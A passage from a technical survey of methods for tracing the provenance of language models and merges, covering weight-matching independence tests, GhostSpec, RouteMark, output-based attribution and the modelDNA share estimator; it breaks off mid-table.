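If the models are unrelated, the original order is as arbitrary as any shuffled one, so the original is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With 99 shuffled copies, it ranks first by chance exactly 1% of the time, whichever similarity measure the tester chose. If model 2 is a fine-tune of model 1, its units are still in the inherited order, and the original should rank above every copy.

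The p-value is exact only if the starting weights favour no particular order of units and the training does not treat units differently according to their position, for example by giving each position its own learning rate. Both conditions concern only model 1, so a developer who knows how it trained its own model can test someone else's without trusting them. Someone who copies the model can escape detection by reordering its units, but nobody can raise the rate of false accusations by tampering with model 2.

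### Matching the hidden units

With T copies, the p-value can't fall below 1/(T + 1), so reaching one in a million would take about a million comparisons. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by using a statistic whose distribution they know. For one layer, they compare every hidden unit of model 1 with every hidden unit of model 2 and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. If model 2 inherited the layer, each unit should match the unit with the same number in the other model. If the models are unrelated, the matching is a random shuffle.

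Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching is to the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and π(i) is the unit matched with unit i. In a layer of four units, a matching that swaps the first two and leaves the others in place gives r = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A perfect match gives 1. By chance, a perfect match would happen once in 24 tries with four units, and a layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008. A standard formula turns r into a p-value. (Strictly, the formula is an approximation, but it is a close one for layers this large.)

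Shuffling one layer doesn't affect the others, so each layer provides a separate p-value. Fisher's method combines these p-values by adding their logarithms. The combined evidence can be very strong even if no single layer is conclusive. For example, 32 layers with a p-value of 0.01 each give a combined p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

### Twenty-one Llama models and Miqu-70B

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, from six separately trained families. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related. The matching tests gave all 69 a p-value too small for the software to represent, below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. The related pairs included some with Llemma-7B, whose further training amounted to more than a third of Llama 2's own. The p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

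Weight distance also worked when the researchers combined it with shuffling. Earlier work had found that two related models are sometimes further apart than two unrelated ones, so distance alone is unreliable. Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself probably corrects for this, because the copies have weights of the same overall size. With 99 copies, every related pair had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible.

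As a harder check for false alarms, the researchers trained two unrelated 7-billion-weight OLMo models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. They applied four tests at four stages of training. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

They also tested Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral AI, against Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again below 10⁻³⁰⁷, compared with 0.57 for Llama 3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, which have the same architecture. The test shows only that two models are related, but because Meta had released Llama 2 first, the result confirmed that Miqu derives from it.

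Shuffling can support much lower p-values than comparison with a few real unrelated models. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used unrelated models as the baseline for a different weight-based score. Seven models unrelated to Llama 2 scored below 0.00005, while Llama 2's known descendants scored at least 0.3. Despite this large gap, seven comparison models can't support a p-value lower than one in eight.

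### What a tiny p-value means for a merge

Zhu and colleagues didn't test any merges, but their proof covers them because model 2 can be any model. Suppose a tester compares a merge with Llama-2-7B. If none of the merge's ancestors is connected to Llama-2, the null hypothesis is true and the error rate holds, regardless of the number of parents or the merging method. If even one parent descends from Llama-2, the null hypothesis is false, and rejecting it is correct.

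It is also correct to reject independence for every other member of the family. In the four-weight example, the parents A and B, the sibling C and the base all go back to one random draw, so C and the merge are not independent. In a real model, C's p-value would probably be as small as A's, and this would not count as a false alarm. The 1% error rate applies to the claim that two models are related. The chance of wrongly naming a parent could be much higher.

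The p-value also does not measure a parent's share. The matching statistic depends on whether the units line up, and in an ordinary merge of siblings they should line up equally well whether that share is 0.1 or 0.9.

A test of parentage would need a different null hypothesis, for instance that the changes from the candidate's own fine-tuning played no part in the merge. Shuffling can't simulate that hypothesis, because all the siblings have their units in the same order and a shuffled copy of C would look like a model from outside the family. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a fine-tune from a model that merely has the same ancestor. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that evaluates a list of candidates jointly and can return an empty set. But the extra candidates in its experiment were unrelated models, which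 are much easier to rule out than siblings.

The matching test could also miss a real ancestor because of the order of the units. If someone used a method such as Git Re-Basin to average models from two families, the merged model's units would be in one family's order, and the test might find no connection to the parent from the other family.

### A second test for disguised models

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for models with reordered units. It uses the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately after the attention step. In Llama and many other models, each hidden unit in this part has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and the up-projection, and the model multiplies their results together. Anyone who moves a unit must move both sets, or the model's outputs will change.

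The test therefore matches the two models' units twice, once by gate activity and once by up-projection activity, and checks whether the matchings agree. If someone has moved unit 1 to position 3, both matchings should pair 1 with 3. For unrelated models, the matchings should have nothing in common.

To see how well this works, the researchers disguised Llama-2-7B by rotating and rescaling its weights in ways that leave its outputs unchanged.

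| Compared with Llama-2-7B | First test (weights) | Second test | HuRef's three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a fine-tune | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | 0.52 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| AmberChat, unrelated | 0.46 | 0.94 | -0.01 to 0.13 |
| OpenLLaMA, unrelated | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.11 |

The disguise defeated the first test and HuRef, but not the second test. The trade-off is that the second test's p-values are no longer provably exact. For the 141 unrelated pairs, they were close to evenly spread between 0 and 1, so in practice they behaved like real p-values, at least for this architecture.

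The researchers also tried to remove the evidence by retraining. One layer at a time, they replaced the feed-forward part of each of Vicuna's 32 layers with a new one, twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the old one. The test still linked every replaced part to Llama-2. The weakest result was a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, for a layer where the new part imitated the old one poorly.

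This helps catch people trying to evade detection, but it makes a match harder to interpret. The test flagged the replacement parts even though they had their own random starting weights and so were independent of Llama-2 by the researchers' definition. A low value for a single layer can therefore result from either copying its weights or closely imitating the layer.

### Tracing layers in Llama 3.2 and StripedHyena

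The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, even if the layers differ in width. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out how Meta had pruned Llama-3.1-8B to make the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They tested every pair of layers and counted a pair as a match if the value was below 0.0001.

All 28 layers of the 3B model matched a layer of the 8B model, in order. The 8B model's four unmatched layers were numbers 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth layer from the eleventh on. At this threshold, we would expect only about 0.09 false matches among the 896 pairs tested. The regular spacing also makes it very unlikely that the matches are accidental.

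The 1B model was harder to trace, with matches for 13 of its 16 layers. Layers 7 to 11 matched layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21 of the 8B model, but the test found no match for layers 12 to 14. If the pattern continued, those three came from layers 24, 27 and 30, and later training obscured the connection. A missing match is therefore only weak evidence that a layer came from somewhere else.

The matching also shows where individual units came from. Meta had reduced the feed-forward width from 14,336 units to 8,192. In the first layer of the 3B model, the surviving units came from all over the original layer.

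StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model whose makers took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. For this pair, the researchers applied the matching statistic from the first test to individual weight matrices. The results for the token embeddings and the first layer were:

| Part | p-value |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention, query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention, key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention, value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
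| Attention, output | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 0.52 |
| Feed-forward, up-projection | 0.72 |
| Feed-forward, down-projection | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |

The model probably inherited its embeddings and most of its attention weights from Mistral. The feed-forward results are puzzling because the three matrices work together, so it would be odd to keep only the last. A single p-value for the whole model would have hidden these differences.

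### How a spliced model would look

Take the earlier example of a splice that stacks layers 1 to 20 of one model, P, on layers 11 to 32 of another, Q. It has 42 layers. If P and Q are fine-tunes of the same base, testing every pair of layers should give the following map:

| Layers of the splice | Matching layers in P | Matching layers in Q | Identical to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 | P |
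| 21 to 42 | 11 to 32 | 11 to 32 | Q |

The two middle columns show the splice, because ten of the family's layers appear twice. But their values are the same for both parents and would be the same for a sibling that wasn't involved. The independence test can recover each layer's position in the original stack, but not which sibling supplied it.

The last column doesn't require any statistics. A tester who has the right candidates can look for layers with identical weights. This could identify a parent among dozens of siblings, which is much harder to do with an average. It fails for a layer that is unchanged from the base in two siblings, and it fails for every layer if someone trained the splice further, as happened with SOLAR-10.7B. The map of positions would probably survive that training, but the tester would again have to tell siblings apart by small differences.

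This is a prediction based on how splices are built, not an experimental result. The public experiments on layer-by-layer matching used pruned and hybrid models, except for Thakur and Khoury's small benchmark of layer grafts.

### GhostSpec and models of different depth

A tester may want one score for two models with different numbers of layers. Comparing layer 21 in each would be pointless if someone had inserted or removed ten layers below it in one of them. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, a weight-based method that first works out which layers correspond.

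GhostSpec uses only the attention weights. In each layer it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix. Someone could rotate or rescale these matrices in pairs without affecting the model's outputs, but the products would stay the same. GhostSpec then rescales the largest singular values of each product to run from 0 to 1.

The alignment has three steps:

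1. Compute the distance between every layer of one model and every layer of the other, as the mean squared difference between their singular values.
2. Match each layer of the shallower model to a layer of the deeper one, keeping both in order. Choose the matching with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty of 0.002 for each layer skipped in between.
3. Average the distances of the matched pairs to get d, and convert it to a score: 1 / (1 + exp(1000 × (d − 0.00371))).

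For the 42-layer splice and its 32-layer parent P, the best path would probably match P's layers 1 to 20 with the first 20 layers of the splice and P's layers 21 to 32 with the last 12, skipping the ten layers in between. Skips affect the choice of path but not the final score, so the ten skipped layers could have come from any model. A high score means only that the deeper model contains something like the whole of the shallower one.

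*Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), the extended version of the paper, tests the alignment on Llama-2-7B and seven models of other depths, from 23 to 40 layers. Five of the seven were relatives and two were not, and the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.92. For a simpler score that tracks the general trend across layers, the alignment gave a gap of 0.66. Cutting off the deeper model's extra layers, or sampling its layers evenly, gave gaps of only 0.32 to 0.47.

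GhostSpec also gave high scores to merges and expanded models:

| Model | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-func-call-slerp, a merge | Llama-2-7B | 0.9760 |
| Triunvirato-7b, a merge | Mistral-7B | 0.9759 |
| Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B, an expansion | Mistral-7B | 0.9758 |
| Camelidae-8x7B, an expansion into several experts | Llama-2-7B | 0.9761 |
| Llama-2-7B with reordered units | Llama-2-7B | 0.9761 |
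| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | Llama-2-7B | 0.5025 |

The formula's maximum is 0.9761, reached when d is zero, and all the relatives score almost that high. GhostSpec is therefore good for identifying a model's family but poor for ranking candidates within it. Wang and colleagues compared the merges with their base models but not with the parents or siblings.

GhostSpec has no error rate of the kind the independence tests have. The researchers chose the threshold, 0.85, because it gave the best results on their 55 pairs of models. On those same pairs, they reported an F1 score, which penalises both missed relatives and false alarms, of 0.987. They later applied the threshold to 12 new pairs from the Qwen2.5 family and got all of them right, but only four of those pairs were unrelated, too few to estimate the false alarm rate.

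GhostSpec scores near the threshold need care. In the dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro, the model scored 0.93 with Qwen2.5-14B and 0.95 with OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B. But Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which have no known connection, scored 0.78 with each other. Wang and colleagues describe the Pangu result as a potential connection that needs further evidence, which seems right. The slightly higher score for the fine-tune is not evidence that Pangu came from it rather than from Qwen2.5-14B itself.

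### The DeepSeek Chimera

Some merges take different kinds of components from different parents. Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly of Experts*, describe DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which TNG Technology Consulting made from two DeepSeek models. Its parents are R1, which reasons at length before answering, and V3-0324, which gives shorter answers. Both are further-trained versions of DeepSeek-V3.

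These models are mixtures of experts. In 58 of their 61 layers, the feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks, called experts. A router picks eight of 256 for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. The files contain 91,991 separate blocks of weights, or tensors, and the method sets the parents' shares for each tensor:

W(merge) = λ₁W(V3-0324) + λ₂W(R1), if the tensor is in the chosen set and the parents' versions differ by more than a threshold

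W(merge) = W(V3-0324), otherwise

For the released Chimera, the chosen set was the routed experts, with λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1. The result is a splice by component:

| Component | Parent |
|---|---|
| Routed experts | R1 |
| Router | V3-0324 |
| Shared experts | V3-0324 |
| Attention | V3-0324 |
| First three layers, which have no routed experts | V3-0324 |
| Embeddings and output layer | V3-0324 |

The Chimera performed about as well as R1 on reasoning benchmarks while producing about 40% fewer tokens. By late May 2025, one hosting service was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day with it.

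A single percentage for each parent would describe this model badly. DeepSeek gives the total size as 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Only one routed expert in 32 is active at a time, so the routed experts must hold about 654 billion weights. R1 therefore supplied about 97% of the Chimera's weights, yet the Chimera's answers are closer in length to V3-0324's than to R1's.

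GhostSpec tests only attention weights, and all of the Chimera's came from V3-0324, so even a version that could distinguish siblings would miss R1 completely. A test restricted to the routed experts would miss V3-0324. A tester with both parents' files could recover the whole table by checking each tensor for an exact copy, except where the parents' tensors are identical.

Ancestry would be harder to determine in other variants. Klagges and colleagues also averaged the two parents at many shares, sometimes in every tensor and sometimes only in the routed experts. In some equal mixtures they averaged only the tensors that differed most, so R1's share was one half in those and zero in the rest. All the merges worked. Reasoning ability rose gradually with R1's share, but one behavior appeared suddenly. When prompted to start reasoning, models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually produced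 the marker that ends R1's reasoning, and those with a smaller share generally didn't. A test based on this behavior would usually miss R1's contribution to a merge that was nearly half R1.

### RouteMark and parents kept as separate experts

Another kind of merge keeps each parent's contribution as a separate expert and trains a router to weight the experts for each input. *RouteMark* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses these routing decisions as a fingerprint. Its experiments used versions of the image model CLIP, not language models.

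The researchers fine-tuned CLIP separately on five image collections, including photographs of cars, satellite images and house numbers. They averaged the five models' attention layers and kept their feed-forward changes as five experts. RouteMark then fingerprints each expert:

1. Run images from all five collections through the merged model.
2. For each collection and layer, record the average score that the router gives the expert, minus the average for all the experts.
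3. Add up the scores over the layers and convert them to proportions, which show the collections the router prefers the expert for.

To check a suspect model, the tester compares both the detailed scores and the proportions with those of the original merge, and averages the two similarities. (The published formula for the first similarity would give two identical fingerprints a score of zero. This must be a sign error, since the paper reports a score of 1 for an expert whose weights someone has only reordered.)

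Different experts in the original merge mostly scored below 0.20 with each other. Reused experts remained easy to recognise after several kinds of tampering:

| Change to the merged model | Average similarity of reused experts |
|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | 0.948 |
| Removing half the weights | 0.914 |
| Fine-tuning and deleting one expert | 0.944 |
| Fine-tuning and adding two experts | 0.942 |
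| Fine-tuning and replacing one expert | 0.941 |

For most reused experts, the right match scored at least 0.6 higher than the next best. New experts had no clear match, as their best score was only 0.06 to 0.10 higher than the second.

He et al. report that RouteMark outperformed the older methods, but some of their figures for those methods look wrong. They give the whole-model PCS as zero after removing the smallest 30% of weights. PCS is a cosine, and the smallest weights contribute very little to it, so the score should have stayed close to 1.

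A more serious problem is that the new experts were trained on different tasks, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The router learns to send car pictures to the expert that is good at cars. It would presumably do the same for an independently trained car expert, which might then have nearly the same fingerprint as the original. Without a test on such an expert, the results show that RouteMark can identify an expert's speciality, but not that it can distinguish a copied expert from an independent one with the same speciality.

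RouteMark also compares one merge with another. A fine-tune has no routing fingerprint until someone puts it behind a router, so the owner of a single parent has nothing to compare with a suspect merge. The tester also needs access to the router's internal scores, and anyone with that access may have the weights too. In that case, it may be simpler to compare each expert's weights with those of the candidate parents, since this kind of merge stores the experts separately.

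## What outputs alone reveal about a merge

A tester with only black-box access to a suspect model, and no embedded mark to look for, has to rely on the model's ordinary answers. These are often enough to recognise a merge's family, although training on the same data can also make models answer alike. They are much less useful for identifying the parents, because models in the same family give such similar answers.

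### Agreement on the next token

Related models tend to continue a sentence in the same way. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a hypothesis test:

1. Write T short, unfinished sentences with no obvious next word, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Give them to the suspect, to the suspected parent and to a set of control models that are definitely not the suspect's ancestors.
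3. Calculate how often the suspect's next token matches each other model's.
4. Check whether the suspect agrees significantly more with the suspected parent than with every control.

If μ₁ is the suspect's agreement with the suspected parent, μ₂ its agreement with a control, and μ the average of the two, the usual statistic for step 4 is

z = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(2μ(1 − μ)/T)

A correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall error rate at 5%. The test can also take a list of candidate parents and pick the one that agrees most with the suspect. That candidate then has to beat the other candidates as well as the controls.

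Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face, one of 100 fine-tunes of ten models and the other of 383 models derived from 57 smaller ones. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true parents. Nearly all the candidates were base models or developers' own instruction-tuned versions, so the task was mostly to pick the right family. They report no results for merges. They selected the first collection using Hugging Face's tag for fine-tunes, which would leave out anything tagged only as a merge.

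With more than 1,000 prompts, the test found more of the true parents but also made more mistakes, because it picked up weaker similarities that didn't come from descent. The 5% limit applies only to the claim that the suspect agrees more with one model than with the others, not to the claim that it descends from that model.

### Controls for a merge with related parents

The choice of controls matters even more for a merge. Suppose A and B are the parents of an equal merge, and C is an uninvolved sibling. On 3,000 prompts, the merge agrees with A 70% of the time, with B 69%, with C 66% and with the closest unrelated model 45%. (These figures are invented, but the z-scores follow from them.)

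| Suspected parent | Compared with | Lowest z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unrelated models | 19.6 | related |
| C | unrelated models | 16.4 | related |
| A | unrelated models and C | 3.3 | related |
| A | unrelated models and B | 0.8 | no evidence |

If all the controls are unrelated, the sibling C passes as easily as a real parent. If B is among the controls, A fails even though both are parents. When A and B are both candidates, neither is clearly ahead, so the test identifies no parent. Even when one is clearly ahead, the test identifies only that one.

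Nikolić and colleagues warn that a control descended from the suspected parent can hide a real relationship. Using fewer controls to avoid this can make the test less accurate. With only four controls, chosen at random, the share of named parents that were correct fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second. For a merge, good controls might be fine-tunes the tester makes from the same base, since none of them can be a parent. The tester would then have to check each candidate separately, without using the other candidates as controls.

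### Shared data or shared weights

Two models can agree closely because they learned from the same text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped, two research models trained separately on nearly the same data. The two agreed on 79.8% of next tokens, more than the 77.1% agreement between Pythia-1.4b and one of its fine-tunes. None of ten control models exceeded 64.5%, so a test based on this agreement would wrongly classify the two Pythia models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The prompts came from the models' own training data, which may have raised the agreement.

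Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in *TokenPrint* with a different measure. They give each model 250 fixed prompts and record its 20 most likely next tokens for each one. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged over the prompts. Two lists with ten tokens in common would score 10/30, or 0.33. Models trained separately on identical data averaged 0.48, fine-tunes and their bases 0.39, and pairs with no known connection 0.22. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, and a correction for shared vocabulary nearly eliminates the difference between them, but the results still show that two models can score high without inherited weights.

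These TokenPrint scores come from a layer just before the end of the network, which an outside tester couldn't see. The final outputs worked slightly better for recognising a family. With the outputs, a pair from the same lineage outscored a pair from different lineages 90% of the time, compared with 86% with the earlier layer. With only the top five output tokens, the figure was 87%.

An owner who has kept training records can avoid mistaking shared data for shared ancestry. Developers usually shuffle their training examples, and models memorise the later ones slightly better. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore correlate the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the owner's examples with the order in which the owner's model was trained on them. If the suspect comes from a separate training run, its probabilities should not depend on that order, even if it was trained on the same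 examples. The test gives an exact p-value, as do the white-box independence tests of Zhu and colleagues.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, so the test needs many examples. Across more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six. Some of these models were averages of several fine-tunes, but the results don't identify them. The test correctly found no connection between Pythia-1.4b and the training order of the deduplicated version (p = 0.15). Pythia-2.8b-deduped appears to be mislabelled on Hugging Face, because it follows the training order of the ordinary version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

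If the suspect model's host doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can estimate them by sampling. On OLMo-7B, sampling one token for each of three million prompts was enough for a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For a merge, the base model's training order can provide strong evidence of the family but can't distinguish the parents, because every fine-tune of that base inherits the same traces of the order.

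### SRAF and prompts that work on descendants

Another approach is to search for strange prompts that make the owner's model give a chosen answer, then check whether a suspect model gives the same answer. Unlike embedding a mark, this leaves the owner's model unchanged, so it can work for models already in circulation. But these prompts often stop working after the model is trained further or merged.

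Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, deal with this by searching on several related models at once. They also vary the chat template, the fixed text that a program puts around a user's message. For N models and K templates, the search maximises

(1/NK) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(chosen answer | prompt, model i, template j)

The prompt contains 64 adjustable tokens inside a small table, which makes it look less like gibberish to a filter. The most reliable search used Llama-2-7B and a pruned version with 2.7 billion weights, with two templates. The researchers tested the prompts on eight merges of Llama-2-7B and WizardMath-7B. (Breadcrumbs and DELLA, like DARE, discard some of the parents' changes before combining the rest.)

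| Model tested | Search on Llama-2 only | Search with pruned version and two templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78% | 98% |
| WizardMath-7B | 30% | 58% |
| Merge: task arithmetic | 58% | 94% |
| Merge: TIES | 38% | 80% |
| Merge: Breadcrumbs | 42% | 80% |
| Merge: Breadcrumbs and TIES | 46% | 80% |
| Merge: DARE and task arithmetic | 24% | 52% |
| Merge: DARE and TIES | 26% | 62% |
| Merge: DELLA | 18% | 54% |
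| Merge: DELLA and task arithmetic | 18% | 60% |
| FuseLLM-7B | 50% | 88% |

Models from other families gave the chosen answer to at most 8% of these stronger prompts, so even the lowest merge result, 52%, is good evidence of descent from Llama-2. FuseLLM's high rate makes sense because its weights came from Llama-2.

However, this was a fairly easy test of merging because Llama-2-7B is WizardMath's base. A plain average of the two is WizardMath with smaller changes from that base. We would expect such a model to respond more like Llama-2 than WizardMath does, and the task arithmetic merge did. The results are little evidence of how well SRAF would find one fine-tune in a merge with another.

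Wang and colleagues also searched on Llama-2 and WizardMath together. This raised the success rate on the merge made with Breadcrumbs and TIES from 46% to 84%, slightly above the rate from searching with the pruned version. They explain that the merge contains weights from both models, so a prompt that works on both is likely to work on their combination. MergePrint's simulated merges help for a similar reason. But the tester has to guess a parent in advance, and prompts from this search worked less than 10% of the time on ordinary fine-tunes of Llama-2.

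Optimising prompts on each candidate in turn and comparing how well they work on the merge doesn't reliably identify a parent. In the SRAF experiments, a search that used a finance fine-tune of Llama-2 also produced strong results on the merges, even though that model wasn't a parent. To single out WizardMath, a tester would need prompts that work on WizardMath and fail on its siblings.

### ProFLingo and LLMmap on EvoLLM-JP

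ProFLingo is an older method that searches for prompts on a single model. LLMmap instead sends a set of questions and turns the answers into a numerical signature. For the AttnDiff comparison, Zhang and colleagues tried both on EvoLLM-JP-7B and FuseLLM-7B:

| Suspect | Compared with | ProFLingo | LLMmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLLM-JP | Shisa-Gamma (parent) | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| EvoLLM-JP | WizardMath (parent) | 0.40 | 0.83 |
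| EvoLLM-JP | Abel (parent) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| FuseLLM | Llama-2 (source of its weights) | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| FuseLLM | OpenLLaMA (teacher only) | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| FuseLLM | MPT (teacher only) | 0.16 | 0.24 |

On ProFLingo, EvoLLM-JP's parents scored only modestly higher than the two teachers that contributed no weights to FuseLLM. A true descendant can score just as low as those teachers. For example, Llemma-7B, which comes from Llama-2, scored only 0.14.

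There was again no uninvolved Mistral fine-tune for comparison, and similarity within the Mistral family could be high. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that ProFLingo's developers measured a score of 0.70 between Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.2, higher than between version 0.1 and any of its fine-tunes. They regard the two versions as independently trained. If so, EvoLLM-JP's ProFLingo scores are weak evidence that a particular model was a parent.

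### Parents and their close relatives

TokenPrint's ranking experiment shows the difficulty most clearly. Wu and colleagues took five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1. They ranked 33 candidates by similarity to each:

| Model tested | Most similar | Second | Rank of documented base |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (0.58) | Qwen2.5-32B (0.57) | 2 |
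| R1-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.32) | Llama-3.1-8B (0.29) | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.31) | R1-Qwen-14B (0.24) | 1 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | R1-Qwen-32B (0.47) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.46) | 2 |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B (0.27) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.26) | 2 |

The documented base ranked in the top two every time, but it ranked first only once. The instruction-tuned sibling ranked first in two cases. The ranking also used the second-to-last layer, so it doesn't measure exactly what an outside tester could achieve.

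Identifying the parents of a merge would be even harder, because each of these five models has only one documented base. The top candidate may also not be a parent. When the researchers removed the correct base from the list, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases.

Outputs do contain differences between close relatives. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers to tell from a single response which of two models wrote it, where guessing would be right half the time:

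| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4 and its 0731 release | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Two releases of Mistral Small | 94% |

More responses should raise these figures. But models with the same brand name don't always share a base, and the 8B and 70B Llama models can't, because they differ in size. The classifier also has to choose one of the models it was trained to recognize, so attributing a merged model's response to one of them wouldn't show that the chosen model was a parent.

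The training-order test may be better at identifying a specific parent. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that it can use any training phase in which the developer shuffled the data. The owner of a fine-tuned model could therefore use the order of its fine-tuning data, which sibling models wouldn't share. However, their main experiments used pretraining data, and fine-tuning supplies far fewer examples. A p-value of 0.01 would require a correlation of about 0.01 with 52,000 examples and about 0.033 with 5,000. Merging would probably also weaken the correlation.

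### Whether outputs can show a parent's share

The closest evidence on shares comes from another experiment by Modarres and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using low-rank adaptation, then applied the learned changes at eight strengths from 0 to 1. This is task arithmetic with a single fine-tune, so the strength is the fine-tune's share in a merge with the model it came from. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish each strength from the original model, and from the next lower strength. Using word choice and spelling patterns, the average accuracies were:

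| Model | Compared with original | Compared with next lower strength |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.5% | 56.5% |

One response therefore gives almost no information about the exact share, but combining many responses could help. If every comparison had the average accuracy and the errors were independent and balanced, a majority vote over about 160 responses would distinguish neighbouring Qwen strengths 95% of the time. For Llama, it would take nearly 3,000 responses. Some neighbouring pairs may still be impossible to separate, because the averages cover both easy and hard comparisons.

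A tester with the candidate parents' weights could build trial merges in different proportions and look for the one whose outputs best match the suspect model's. But the tester would need to know all the parents and the merging method, and different merges might produce very similar outputs. None of the studies discussed here tries to estimate a parent's share of an unknown merge from its outputs.

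## Recovering each parent's share from the weights, 2026

A merged model's weights can reveal much more about each parent's share than its outputs can. In July 2026, Bin Adil and Aamir released modelDNA, a tool that estimates the shares from a small sample of the weights. With the right list of candidate parents, the estimates can be within about 0.01 of the published recipe. If a parent is missing from the list, the tool still returns shares, but they don't describe the recipe.

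### Sampling the same positions in every model

A 7-billion-weight model takes up roughly 15 GB, of which modelDNA reads only 100 to 300 MB, in about two minutes and without a graphics processor. In each weight matrix it picks 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights. The choice of blocks looks random but depends only on a fixed seed, the matrix's role in the network, its layer and its size. The tool therefore reads exactly the same positions in any two models of the same shape. (It can also read many quantised files. A four-bit copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 had a similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model.)

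Matching positions are useful because a weighted average applies the same formula to every weight. In the four-weight example, suppose a tester reads only the first and third weights of the merge, 1.014 and 0.186. These are still 0.7 times A's weights plus 0.3 times B's, the same proportions as in the whole model.

This holds exactly for averages and for task arithmetic, if the base model counts as an ingredient. It nearly holds for SLERP, which barely differs from averaging when the parents are closely related.

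DARE and TIES do not follow the rule at individual weights. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that the deviations average out and leave the estimated shares unbiased. For DARE, this follows from the rescaling step, which keeps each change's expected value the same. It is more doubtful for TIES because the sign vote favours parents with large changes, so the average influence of a parent with small changes can be well below its nominal share.

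### From raw weights to task vectors

The fit starts from a list of candidates, which should include the base, and looks for the combination closest to the merge:

θ(merge) ≈ α₀θ(base) + α₁θ₁ + … + αₙθₙ

Least-squares regression would choose the α values that minimise the total squared error, but all the candidates are nearly the same. In the four-weight example, A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.9996, and Bin Adil and Aamir give 0.99 or more as typical for real parents. Very different sets of shares therefore produce almost the same weights, so a small error in the data can cause a large error in the shares.

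The solution is to require the shares to add up to one. The base's share is then one minus all the others. Substituting that into the formula and moving the base to the left gives

θ(merge) − θ(base) ≈ α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ

The large component that all the models inherited has dropped out. What remains is a regression of the merge's own changes on the candidates' task vectors, which usually point in quite different directions. (If the tester doesn't have the base, any other candidate can take its place on the left. The regression then uses differences from that candidate.)

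The worked example is easy to solve backwards. Subtracting the base from the merge leaves (0.014, 0.006, -0.014, 0.006). Because the three task vectors are orthogonal, the best share for each candidate is

αᵢ = (θ(merge) − θ(base)) · τᵢ / ‖τᵢ‖²

and the squared length ‖τᵢ‖² is 0.0008 for all three.

| Candidate | Task vector | Product with the merge's changes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
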